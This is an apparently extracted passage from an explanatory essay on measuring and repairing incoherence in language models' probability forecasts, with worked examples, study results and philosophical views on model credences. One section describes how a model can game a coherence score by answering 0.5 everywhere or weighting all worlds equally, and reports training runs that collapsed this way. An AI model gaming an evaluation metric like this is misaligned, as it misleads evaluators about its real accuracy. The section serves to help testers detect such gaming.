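Dragonevskiy cites proofs that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a model assigns probability 1 to each of a hundred complicated sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", those probabilities are coherent exactly when all hundred sentences can be true together. A fast method for checking coherence would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any such set of sentences can be true together, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in all cases.

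The usual compromise is to check many small groups of propositions instead of the whole list. If every group has at most, say, three propositions, the work grows manageably with the length of the list. Dragonevskiy proves that the largest neutral/sum loss among the groups never exceeds the loss for the full list, and that allowing larger groups can raise that largest loss but not lower it.

But a list can pass every small check and still be badly incoherent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat run a race with no ties, and a model gives 0.9 to each of these:

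- Ann finishes ahead of Ben.
- Ben finishes ahead of Cat.
- Cat finishes ahead of Ann.

Any two of these propositions can have any combination of truth values, so checking them in pairs finds no incoherence. But all three cannot be true together, so coherent probabilities for them sum to at most 2, whereas the reported probabilities sum to 2.7. The nearest coherent credences are 0.667 each, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of about 23 cents per dollar staked. Checking propositions in groups of three would detect this loop but would miss a loop of four runners. Checks on small groups can therefore prove that a model is incoherent, but not that it is coherent.

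Dragonevskiy shows that repairing only what the small checks find, by moving to the nearest list that passes all of them, still improves the Brier score in every world by at least the squared distance moved. The earlier proof for the coherent set also applies here, because it requires only a convex set that contains every world.

This guarantee requires correcting all the groups together. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that corrects its answer to each question separately, by asking one related question and reconciling the two answers. Suppose it gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Reconciling the first question with its paraphrase gives about 0.55, and reconciling the paraphrase with its own paraphrase gives about 0.65. The corrected answers to these equivalent questions still differ by 0.1. Correcting all three answers together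 would give 0.6 for each.

A tester can often avoid the problem by keeping event sets small. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, each set contains an original question and related questions generated from it, for an average of about seven questions in total. Sets this small are easy to correct exactly, but contradictions between sets remain.

### Several answers at the same distance

The rain and train reports have infinitely many nearest coherent assignments by sum distance. The probability of rain can be anything from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability of no rain is 1 minus that. The probability of a late train can be anything from 0.3 to 0.4, but "rain and a late train" must have the same probability. Every such assignment is 0.2 from the reports.

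A linear programming solver returns only one of these solutions, and which one depends on the software. Many solvers return a corner of the solution set, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for a late train. Two people who run the same calculation with different software could therefore get different probabilities of rain without either making a mistake.

One solution is to report the whole range. After finding the minimum distance of 0.2, we can run two more linear programs that minimise and maximise the probability of rain while keeping the distance at 0.2. They give 0.5 and 0.6. If a decision, such as whether to take an umbrella, would be the same at both ends of the range, the tie doesn't affect it.

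If a single assignment is needed, choosing the tied assignment that is nearest by Euclidean distance makes the result reproducible. Here, that assignment gives 0.55 for rain and 0.35 for a late train.

De Bona and Staffel show that if the reports on a partition sum to more than 1, a coherent assignment is nearest by sum distance exactly when it raises none of them. If they sum to less than 1, the condition is that it lowers none of them. So for the three goal forecasts, subtracting equally, rescaling, and taking the whole 0.2 from "no goals" all give assignments that tie for nearest.

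### Unwanted certainty

The corrected rain and train probabilities give a late train on a dry day a probability of 0. Anyone who adopted them and then learned that the train was late would become certain that it had rained. Seeing a dry pavement could not change their mind, because updating on evidence never raises a probability of 0.

Correcting a broken inequality usually has this effect, because the two probabilities are moved only until they are equal. Pooling the ceasefire forecasts at 0.275 likewise implies that a ceasefire has no chance of first coming between June and September.

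Breaking ties differently does not help, because every assignment nearest by sum distance or largest-gap distance also gives zero probability to a late train on a dry day. Switching to the log score does not help either if that combination is missing from the list of propositions. The table compares some other remedies.

| Treatment | Probability of a late train on a dry day | Probability of rain if the train is late |
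|---|---|---|
| Nearest assignment | 0 | 100% |
| Minimum weight of 0.01 for every world | 0.01 | 97% |
| Minimum weight of 0.05 for every world | 0.05 | 87% |
| Extra report of 0.1 for a late train on a dry day | 0.033 | 91% |
| Reports treated as noisy readings | 0.032 | 91% |

A minimum weight for each world is easy to add to the quadratic program, but the answer then depends on the minimum chosen and on how finely one divides the worlds. For example, adding an unrelated question about a bus to the list would split "dry, train late" into two worlds and double its minimum.

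Asking the model about the missing combination uses the model's own information. If it gives 0.1 to a dry day with a late train, this and the 0.4 for rain with a late train should sum to the probability of a late train, but their sum of 0.5 exceeds the reported 0.3 by 0.2. Dividing the correction equally among the three numbers lowers the dry case to 0.033. This remedy assumes that the new answer is informative, and it fails if the model reports 0.05 or less, because the nearest coherent assignment still gives the dry case 0.

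The log score does help once the combination is on the list, because a report of 0.05 then becomes about 0.037 instead of 0. The log score never reduces a positive report to exactly 0 in a repair of this kind, because the last part of the reduction would always add more to the distance from the original reports than it removed elsewhere.

One can also treat each report as a coherent credence plus a random error, and average all the coherent assignments, weighted by how well they fit the reports. The table assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 and that all coherent assignments were equally likely beforehand. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the dry case would get only 0.007, so this method needs a good estimate of the size of the errors. It also assumes that the model has coherent credences behind its reports, which may not be true.

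If the model is still available, asking it about the missing combination seems the best of these options. Otherwise, it is safer to use the corrected numbers only for the listed propositions and not to draw conclusions about rain given a late train.

### Propositions outside the list

The weights on the worlds imply probabilities for some other propositions. With the corrected weights for rain and the train, "it rains or the train is late" has probability 0.35 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.55. These implied probabilities are useful for finding out what a set of reports commits a model to.

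The corrected numbers do not determine the probabilities of other propositions. Nothing in the list concerns the bus, so "it rains and the bus is late" could have any probability from 0 to 0.55. These limits are the proposition's minimum and maximum probabilities over all the distributions that produce the corrected numbers. Dragonevskiy, following the statistician Peter Walley, calls them the natural extension. A narrower range would need further assumptions, for example that the bus and the weather are independent.

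When several coherent assignments tie for nearest, the limits on a proposition's probability are wider. By sum distance, the nearest assignments can give "it rains and the train is on time" any probability from 0.1 to 0.3. De Bona and Staffel's advice for forming new opinions without adding incoherence would permit any of these values.

Two new credences can each be within their limits but together increase an agent's incoherence. For example, "it rains or the train is late" can have any credence from 0.5 to 0.6. But if the agent chooses 0.6, "it rains and the train is on time" must have a credence of at least 0.2. A credence of 0.1 would then increase the agent's incoherence, though it would be acceptable alone. One therefore has to recalculate the limits after every new credence.

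### Conditional credences

Conditional credences require a different method because averaging the credences of two coherent agents can produce incoherent ones. Suppose one agent is certain that it will rain and that the train will be late. Another has credence 0.5 in rain and is certain that the train will be on time if it rains. Their average credences are 0.75 in rain, 0.5 in rain and a late train, and 0.5 in a late train given rain. But coherence requires the last to be 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The coherent assignments therefore no longer form a convex set, so the methods above do not apply directly.

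De Bona and Staffel avoid this by using Potyka's measure. For a credence of *c* in A given E, the violation is the difference between P(A and E) and *c* × P(E). This difference is linear in the weights on the worlds because *c* is fixed, so minimising the sum of the absolute violations is a linear program.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to a late train given rain, and 0.4 to both rain and a late train. The first two numbers imply that the third should be 0.3. The smallest possible total violation is 0.1. Every solution that achieves it keeps rain at 0.6 and puts the probability of both events between 0.3 and 0.4, so the probability of a late train given rain can be anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.67.

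The log-score repair of Paleka and colleagues gives a single answer for this case. It changes the probability of rain to 0.628, of a late train given rain to 0.555, and of both to 0.348. The last number is the log-odds average of the reported 0.4 and the implied 0.3.

The violation measure gives little weight to credences conditional on improbable events. If E has probability 0.01, changing the credence in A given E by 0.5 changes the violation by only 0.005. This weighting is reasonable for measuring betting losses, but less suitable for someone who wants to know what to expect after a rare disaster.

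### Planning for new evidence

In this calculation, an agent's plan for responding to evidence works like a conditional credence. De Bona and Staffel's tolerant conditionalization says that such plans should not add to the guaranteed betting loss. A plan therefore passes if at least one of the nearest coherent assignments, measured by sum distance, gives the planned credence as a conditional probability.

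The example of Jane and Clara shows how the test works. Both assign credence 0.4 to "rain and a late train", 0.4 to "rain and a punctual train", 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain. The first two credences sum to 0.8, which is 0.1 less than their credence in rain.

1. Raising those two by a total of 0.1 is the cheapest repair. Lowering the probability of rain would cost more, because the probability of no rain would have to rise as well.
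2. If "rain and a late train" receives an amount *s* of the 0.1, the probability of a late train given rain is (0.4 + *s*)/0.9. As *s* goes from 0 to 0.1, this goes from 4/9 to 5/9, and every plan in that range is equally acceptable.
3. Jane plans a credence of 0.5 in a late train if it rains, which matches *s* = 0.05.
4. Clara plans 0.3, which would require "rain and a late train" to have probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The nearest assignments give it at least 0.4, so her plan adds a violation of 0.13 to her loss of 0.1.

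Euclidean distance would pick 0.5 because it treats the two kinds of train journey alike. The choice of repair matters more when the first two credences differ. If they were 0.6 and 0.2, the sum distance would allow any plan from 0.67 to 0.78, Euclidean distance would give 0.73, and rescaling, which preserves their three-to-one ratio, would give 0.75.

Under tolerant conditionalization, an agent should sometimes depart from a conditional credence she already has. Suppose Clara's current credence in a late train given rain is 0.3, the same as the credence she plans to adopt if it rains. Her loss before making any plan is then 0.23. Planning to stick to 0.3 after learning that it rained would raise the loss to 0.36, because the bettor can exploit the same error twice, while planning to adopt 4/9 would leave it at 0.23.

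Dividing one credence by another, as the usual formula for conditional probability does, can also give a bad plan when the credences are incoherent. De Bona and Staffel change the credence in no rain from 0.1 to 0.2 and leave the other three unchanged. The agent then divides 0.4 by 0.9 and adopts a conditional credence of 4/9. But the two credences of 0.4 and the 0.2 for no rain already sum to 1, which suggests that the 0.9 for rain is the mistake. The nearest coherent assignments lower it to 0.8, so the only plan that adds nothing to the loss is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

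Tolerant conditionalization also applies to an agent that learns nothing new. If the "evidence" is a logical truth, the only plan that satisfies the rule is to move to a coherent assignment nearest by sum distance.

The rule has the same problem with unwanted certainty as the repairs it relies on. With the original rain and train reports, every nearest assignment gives rain a probability of 1 given that the train is late. A plan to become certain of rain after learning that the train is late therefore adds nothing to the loss of 0.2, while a more sensible plan to move to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.23. If the model learned instead that the train was late on a dry day, any plan would pass, because the nearest assignments give that event probability 0.

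## Whether correcting a model's probabilities makes them more accurate

Moving a list of forecasts to the nearest coherent list always improves its total Brier score, as the earlier proof showed. But the score on any single question may not improve, and people often care about just one. When researchers have corrected language models' forecasts for coherence, the answers they cared about have sometimes improved a little and sometimes got worse.

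### Pooled human forecasts

The method is older than language models. Osherson and Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle, which pools the forecasts of a panel of experts and moves the pool to the nearest coherent list by Euclidean distance. If every expert is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average. The method also gives a coherent answer when experts contradict themselves or skip questions, which plain averaging may not. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) reports that Osherson and Vardi found the method improved the accuracy of panel members' forecasts on real data.

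Later researchers gave more weight to the more coherent forecasters. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a quiz in which students gave probabilities to related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The researchers made each student's answers coherent, then compared an average weighted by the students' original coherence with an unweighted one. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. It worked best when related statements were far apart in the quiz. A student who knows it was Armstrong will answer coherently even after forgetting their earlier answers, but one who is guessing probably won't.

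### A test on a language model's forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compares several corrections on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics. The forecaster was GPT-5.1 with a web search limited to pages published before each question's release.

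For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its negation, a series of broader or narrower versions, and in some cases the other members of a partition. A language model checked the logical relations, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 150 approved groups they inspected by hand. GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise these forecasts. It receives all the questions in a group, together with GPT-5.1's probabilities and written reasoning, and answers one of them "yes" or "no". The revised forecast is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The training penalty had three parts of about equal weight: the Brier score on the original questions, the incoherence within each group, and the squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts.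 Because the Brier score covered only the original questions, the generated questions didn't need known outcomes.

The table gives changes relative to GPT-5.1's uncorrected forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The Brier scores cover only the original questions. "Sum violations" combines negations and partitions. "Order violations" counts cases where a narrower event got a higher probability than a broader one.

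| Correction | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 with the reasoning, no training | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers coherent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

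Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy less than half as much as averaging ten runs did. The trained model was the most accurate, lowering the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, and it reduced the three kinds of violation by 82% to 90%. Its advantage in accuracy was statistically significant over projection but not over the ten-run average (p = 0.21).

### When the total improves and one answer gets worse

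The theorem guarantees that projection improves the total score over all the projected questions in every world. The researchers scored only the original question in each group, so the small gain from projection is consistent with the theorem.

Projection changes the earlier forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45. If it rains, the Brier score for "rain" worsens from 0.16 to 0.2025, and the score for "no rain" improves from 0.25 to 0.2025. The total falls from 0.41 to 0.405, as the theorem guarantees.

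Something similar would have happened to GPT-5.1 if the researchers had corrected only its negations. Let *a* be the direct forecast for a question and *b* the forecast implied by the answer to its negation. Projection replaces both with their average, whose Brier score is

½(score of *a*) + ½(score of *b*) − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

GPT-5.1's average Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations, and the squared gap between *a* and *b* averaged 0.0468. With these figures, the formula gives the corrected forecasts a score of about 0.1524 on both sets. The correction would have improved the score on the negations by about 14% and slightly worsened the score on the original questions. The sum of the two scores would have fallen from 0.3281 to 0.3047.

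Equal averaging fails here because GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the negations, perhaps due to their less natural wording. Giving the direct forecast three quarters of the weight would have lowered the score on the original questions to about 0.1491, a 1.7% improvement. That weight was chosen using the test results, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier questions with known outcomes.

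The guarantee also requires the logical relations between the questions to be correct. One of the earlier questions about Elon Musk was whether he would be removed as chief executive of Tesla, and the other was whether he would still hold the job. A forecaster who thinks he may resign could coherently answer 0.1 and 0.7. If a tester treats the questions as exact opposites, projection changes the answers to 0.2 and 0.8. If Musk then resigns, the answer to both questions is no, and the total Brier score worsens from 0.50 to 0.68.

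### Why reasoning helped more than coherence

Projection compromises between inconsistent probabilities regardless of which has better evidence. The researchers illustrate this with two forecasts about a candidate. The reasoning for "wins by at least 1%" might concern nomination procedures, while the reasoning for "wins by at least 5%" might concern the economy and the polls. A model with access to both lines of reasoning can combine the evidence instead of averaging the probabilities.

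The results support this explanation. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved accuracy by only 2.7%, about the same as projection. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts less accurate when the researchers gave it the numbers and the logical rules and told it to satisfy the rules, even though they also asked for its best judgment and warned it against arbitrary adjustments. When it had the reasoning but not the rules, it improved accuracy by 5.8% and left most of the violations in place.

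Using related questions contributed little to accuracy. When the researchers instead trained the model on ten separate runs of the same question, accuracy improved by 8.9%, which was not clearly different from the 9.3% improvement with related questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining several searches and arguments. Training without the coherence penalty also made no clear difference to accuracy (a 9.7% improvement), but the model then removed only about half of the sum violations and just over a third of the order violations.

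Averaging the forecasts from several runs works for a similar reason. Unlike projection, it also guarantees that the Brier score on each question is no worse than the average of the runs' scores, whatever the outcome.

Averaging reduces random incoherence but not systematic incoherence. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten of them cuts the random part of the squared violation to a tenth. For negations, averaging reduced the mean squared violation by 76%, which implies that about 15% of the original violation was systematic. For partitions the reduction was 21%, which implies that about three quarters was systematic. Averaging more runs would therefore do little to make GPT-5.1's probabilities for partitions sum to 1, and they would still need projection or training.

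### Correcting each answer as it is given

Paleka and colleagues built a corrector called ArbitrageForecaster that anyone can put around an existing forecaster. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Generate logically related questions, such as a negation or a paraphrase.
2. Ask the forecaster about each of them separately.
3. Find the coherent probabilities that a trader would bet on to make the largest guaranteed profit against the forecaster's answers. These are the nearest coherent probabilities under the log score.
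4. Return the corrected probability for the original question and discard the others.

Because each question gets its own correction, the final answers can still contradict each other, as in the earlier example with two paraphrases. Applying the corrector to its own output reduces the problem but quickly becomes expensive. With all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules, one layer of correction takes 49 calls to a language model per answer, and *r* layers take 49 to the power *r*. They estimated that with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, one layer would cost about $0.02 per question and four layers about $2,500.

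They therefore tested only a few rules. The table gives results on questions from news articles. A violation again means a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01. The negation and paraphrase rows use four layers. The last row uses a single layer, but each answer is corrected four times, with new related questions each time.

| Rule used for correction | Negation violations | Paraphrase violations | Conjunction violations | Brier score |
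|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 53% | 18% | 5% | 0.173 |

The forecaster became more coherent on whichever of these rules the corrector used. But correcting for negation made the forecasts about 9% less accurate and more than tripled the violations of the conjunction rule. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably make forecasts more accurate, or more coherent on other rules.

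Correcting for negation can break the conjunction rule when the model handles some negations better than others. Suppose it gives 0.3 to P, 0.7 to "not P", 0.2 to "P and Q" and 0.5 to "not both P and Q". The first pair needs no correction because it already sums to 1. Correcting the second pair raises "P and Q" to 0.33, which is higher than the 0.3 for P.

Correcting for paraphrases had a better effect on accuracy. Four layers of correction produce a weighted average of the log-odds for five wordings of the question. This improved the Brier score by about 5%, and most of the improvement came from the first layer, which averages only two wordings. A user can get that benefit without the corrector by asking the question in several ways and averaging the answers.

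### Losses between question formats

Training can make a model more coherent before it answers. Dragonevskiy tried this with small models, having decided beforehand not to go ahead if the median neutral/sum loss was below 0.05 for every model tested, because that would be too little incoherence to justify the project. The test used small groups of related statements about real and invented things, including negations, paraphrases and conjunctions.

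The project did not meet its own condition. The medians for three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001, and the median for a fourth model, SmolLM3, was 0.019. Dragonevskiy accepted that the project had failed on the chosen measure, then looked at the data again.

The second analysis found large losses that did not show in the medians. A bettor could exploit the difference between the probabilities a model gave when asked about the same proposition in a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average guaranteed profit was 0.15 per unit staked for the smallest model, which means its two probabilities differed by about 0.3 on average. The profit was 0.064 for the largest model and 0.021 for the middle one, so larger models were not always more consistent.

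The largest model's errors were concentrated where its knowledge seemed weak. On negations and paraphrases, its median loss was zero for capital cities but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. It also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, which makes many checks easy to pass, so its near-zero overall median was not good evidence of sensible probabilities.

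Dragonevskiy offers a mathematical reason to expect losses between formats. In the example, half of the training texts are by an author who asserts a claim, and half are by an author who denies it. The first author uses format 1 in 80% of texts, and the second uses format 2 in 80%. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim 0.8 in format 1 and 0.2 in format 2. More data would not change these numbers, because both are correct predictions of what an author would write. The observed losses fit this account, but Dragonevskiy cautions that finding a pattern afterwards does not test the theory.

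### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy next trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for wrong answers to factual questions. A second penalty equaled the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's answers to negations and to the same question in different formats.

In four training runs, the betting penalty almost eliminated the loss on negations, but two of the resulting models did no better than chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave 0.5 to everything. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the truth.

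The factual training had not prevented this because it did not cover the propositions in the bets. A second experiment added an anchor to the truth, a Brier penalty on those propositions whenever their truth was known. The table gives averages over ten runs for "facts only" and for the version with the anchor, and over the original four runs for the version without it.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and anchor |
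|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean loss between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The anchor may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also used a weaker betting penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged partly by accuracy. But four further runs that combined the anchor with the original, stronger penalty also avoided the collapse on chained comparisons.

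In a later comparison without the bettor, the anchor reduced the median loss on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the loss between formats. The improvement between formats therefore came from the bettor.

There is little evidence that the added coherence made the model more accurate. The difference between 83% and 85% on new facts is within the variation between runs. The result is still useful because the model became far more coherent with no clear loss of accuracy. Stability is less certain in larger models. With the same settings, one of four runs of the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 51% on factual questions, although four exploratory runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger anchor had no such drop.

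Dragonevskiy also tried projection without any training, on 206 pairs of statements. It raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61% but lowered it on paraphrase pairs from 50% to 47%. This does not contradict the theorem either, because accuracy here means the share of answers on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose a false statement gets 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in another, so that only the second answer is on the correct side. Projection changes both to 0.6, which puts both on the wrong side but improves the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72.

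### How a model can game a coherence score

Any coherent list of probabilities has a loss of zero, however inaccurate it is. Training a model only to lower its loss therefore doesn't favor accurate probabilities over other coherent ones. Paleka and colleagues warned of this in 2024, noting that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

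Adding more coherence rules makes it harder for a model to score perfectly without knowing the subject, but cannot prevent it. A model that always answers 0.5 fails on partitions with three or more members, such as the four ranges in the stock test. But a model could pass every possible coherence test by giving every world equal weight and adding up the weights of the worlds in which each proposition is true. To do this in separate conversations, it would have to work out the logic of each question, so a perfect score would be evidence of some skill, though the model would not need to know anything about the weather or the trains.

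People can get good coherence scores in the same way. In a task where participants worked out probabilities from statistics about turtles, Collins and colleagues found four who had answered 0.5 to every question. Weighting by coherence gave these people a large influence on the group's answer. Under the strongest weighting, groups of 100 sometimes did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of them.

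A tester can catch both kinds of collapse by scoring the model on some questions with known answers. For forecasts about the distant future, these could be similar questions that resolve within a few weeks. The tester can also check the spread of the answers, since a model that gives nearly everything 0.5, or nearly everything 0 or 1, is suspect even if it is coherent.

### Choosing a correction

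Projection makes sense when someone will use all the answers together and is sure of the logical relations between them, as when a company sets prices for a series of election bets. If only one answer matters, it is safer to use past questions to check whether the related answers are about as accurate as the direct one, and to give them less weight if they are not.

For a single important forecast, averaging several runs is usually the better first step, though how much it helps depends on how much the runs differ. Andrews and Sarkar's most coherent model almost always repeated its answers, so for a model like that, varying the wording or the search would be more promising than repeating the same prompt. One can then project the averaged probabilities. The theorem applies to them too, so projecting cannot worsen their total Brier score.

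Asking a model to reconsider its answers together is worthwhile if the prompt includes the evidence and reasoning behind each one. When given only the numbers and the rules, GPT-5.1 produced forecasts that were perfectly coherent but less accurate than before. It seems better to let the model weigh the evidence freely and use projection for the arithmetic.

Retraining takes the most work and requires access to a model's weights, so it suits an organisation that makes many forecasts of the same kind and has many past questions with known outcomes. The training penalty should include a proper score on those outcomes as well as any penalty for incoherence. Before using the new model, the organisation should compare it with a plain average of several runs on questions left out of training, because that average takes little work to produce and is hard to improve on.

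## Whether the nearest coherent function is what the model believes

Projection changes reports of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45. Someone might interpret the new numbers as what the model should have reported, as a useful summary of what it did report, or as its actual credences. Only the third interpretation assumes that the model has credences. Even if 0.55 is the best number to report, it may not be what the model believes. When a teacher corrects a pupil's answer from 13 to 12, the correction doesn't show that the pupil thought the answer was 12.

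In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, as a description of facts about the models. They consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

### Coherent credences behind noisy reports

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, assume that a person has coherent probabilities "in some sense" and distorts them when putting them into numbers. The laws of probability then help to recover the originals. Similarly, a surveyor who measures the sides and angles of a triangular field usually gets numbers that no triangle could have, but the field still has a definite shape, and the surveyor uses the laws of geometry to estimate it.

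In their first example, one of the three estimated how another would die, giving probabilities of 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to any other disease and 0.12 to an unnatural death. These sum to 0.95 instead of 1. Assuming a natural death, the same person gave 0.41 to heart failure and 0.31 to cancer, which makes heart failure 1.32 times as likely as cancer, while the earlier numbers make it 1.22 times as likely. On the measurement view, these faults arose when the person turned an opinion into numbers, and the opinion itself may have been coherent.

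This view gives projection a clear justification. Suppose each report *p*ᵢ is a true credence *q*ᵢ plus an error. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normal with the same variance σ², and that all coherent assignments were equally likely beforehand. The probability of the reports is then proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² / 2σ²),

which is largest when the sum of squared gaps is smallest. The most probable true credences are therefore the nearest coherent ones by Euclidean distance.

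Other kinds of error lead to other distances. If the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the most probable credences are the nearest by sum distance. If errors have the same variance on the log-odds scale, one should use Euclidean distance in log-odds. Lindley and colleagues prefer that scale for some calculations because people assess probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely than those near one half. The nearest coherent function depends on the distance chosen, but a defender of the measurement view can treat that choice as a hypothesis about errors and check it against how repeated answers vary.

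This check is hard to do with people, because they remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A language model doesn't remember its earlier answers in a new conversation, so the measurement view is easier to test on models than on the people it was meant for.

Lindley and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that a person with access to coherent probabilities would have no reason to give incoherent ones. They answer that someone can judge carelessly at first, then find and repair the inconsistencies on reflection, perhaps with pencil and paper. That is true, but it shows only that people can become coherent by reflecting, not that they already had coherent probabilities.

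Someone who only wants to know whether it will rain does not have to decide what the forecaster really thinks. In what Lindley and colleagues call the external approach, an observer treats the forecaster's reports as evidence about the weather, like a barometer reading, and updates their own probabilities. This requires an opinion about how the reports relate to rain.

### Credences as the best interpretation of behaviour

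In the 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis answered, roughly, that they should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what he does, given the life he has led. Interpretationists hold that no further fact about Karl's beliefs could make the best interpretation wrong.

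Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage provided the mathematics for a strict version of this view. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one credence function, paired with a utility function, represents the person as maximising expected utility. Real preferences don't obey the axioms perfectly, so most interpretationists accept an approximate fit. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* describes one such view, drawn from Lewis's later work, in which your credences and utilities are the most natural functions that approximately match your betting behaviour.

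If only coherent functions are candidates for what an agent believes, its incoherent answers have to count as slips, and it is easy to conclude that the best coherent fit is what the agent believes. We often treat people this way. If a friend says that there is a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance that it stays dry, they probably think that rain is slightly more likely than not, and nobody would press them on the inconsistency.

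One objection to defining credences by preferences is Zynda's argument, made in 2000, that the same preferences fit more than one kind of belief function. Suppose we replace each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. An agent with *p* = 0.6 for rain now has a belief of 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in no rain. These sum to 11, but a certainty gets 10, so the new function isn't additive. If the agent values a $1 bet at (*b* − 1)/9 dollars, though, they will still pay 60 cents for the bet on rain. We therefore can't tell from the preferences alone that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities.

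An interpretationist can reply that the representation with *p* is simpler, because the one with *b* adds 1 and multiplies by 9 only to undo both steps before every decision. This is a fair reason to prefer *p*, but it makes what the agent believes depend on simplicity as well as behaviour.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. Nobody could derive credences from the monk's preferences, yet the monk surely has opinions about the weather. A language model that has only learned to predict text may be similar, containing a great deal of information about the weather without preferring any outcome to another. Interpretationists can still attribute beliefs to such a model by counting its answers to questions as behaviour, but they then need an account of how answers express belief, which the theory of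 preferences doesn't supply.

In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that these theorems can't serve as the foundation for decision theory, partly because real people's preferences violate the axioms. We can't use a theorem about consistent preferences to work out what credences an inconsistent person has. We can still look for the closest coherent fit, but it needs to explain the person's behaviour better than a theory that gives them incoherent credences.

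Treating credences as coherent by definition also risks making coherence trivial, because it would make no sense to advise anyone to make their credences coherent. The interpretationist would have to say that the advice is about answers and choices. The distance from a model's reports to the coherent set would then measure how badly the model expresses its credences, rather than how incoherent those credences are.

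### Incoherent credences as real states

De Bona and Staffel treat incoherent credences as states that people really have. They cite psychological studies in which people's credences broke the probability rules, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly, and add that people seem to update such credences all the time without becoming more and more confused. Their account attaches credences to sentences, so an agent can have different credences in two sentences that mean the same thing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" and 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures", both numbers could be its real credences on this view. The nearest coherent function then describes a different agent, and the distance to it measures how far the actual agent is from coherence.

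Realism's main attraction is that it can explain mistakes. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 50 cents for a $1 bet on no rain. Credences of 0.6 and 0.5 explain both purchases, whereas credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would explain neither without assuming a separate error for each.

But a realist can also attribute separate beliefs to a model too easily. If the model's credence may differ for every wording, it could equally differ for every conversation, and a list of its credences would then be just a list of its answers. To avoid this, a realist needs evidence that the state behind an answer has other effects, such as guiding the model's choices.

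### Answers with no single state behind them

The remaining possibility is that the answers don't come from a single state of belief, coherent or not. Andrews and Sarkar allow for this by attributing coherence to a model's responses rather than to its beliefs. Goldstein goes further and argues that the way language models choose words makes incoherent answers unavoidable.

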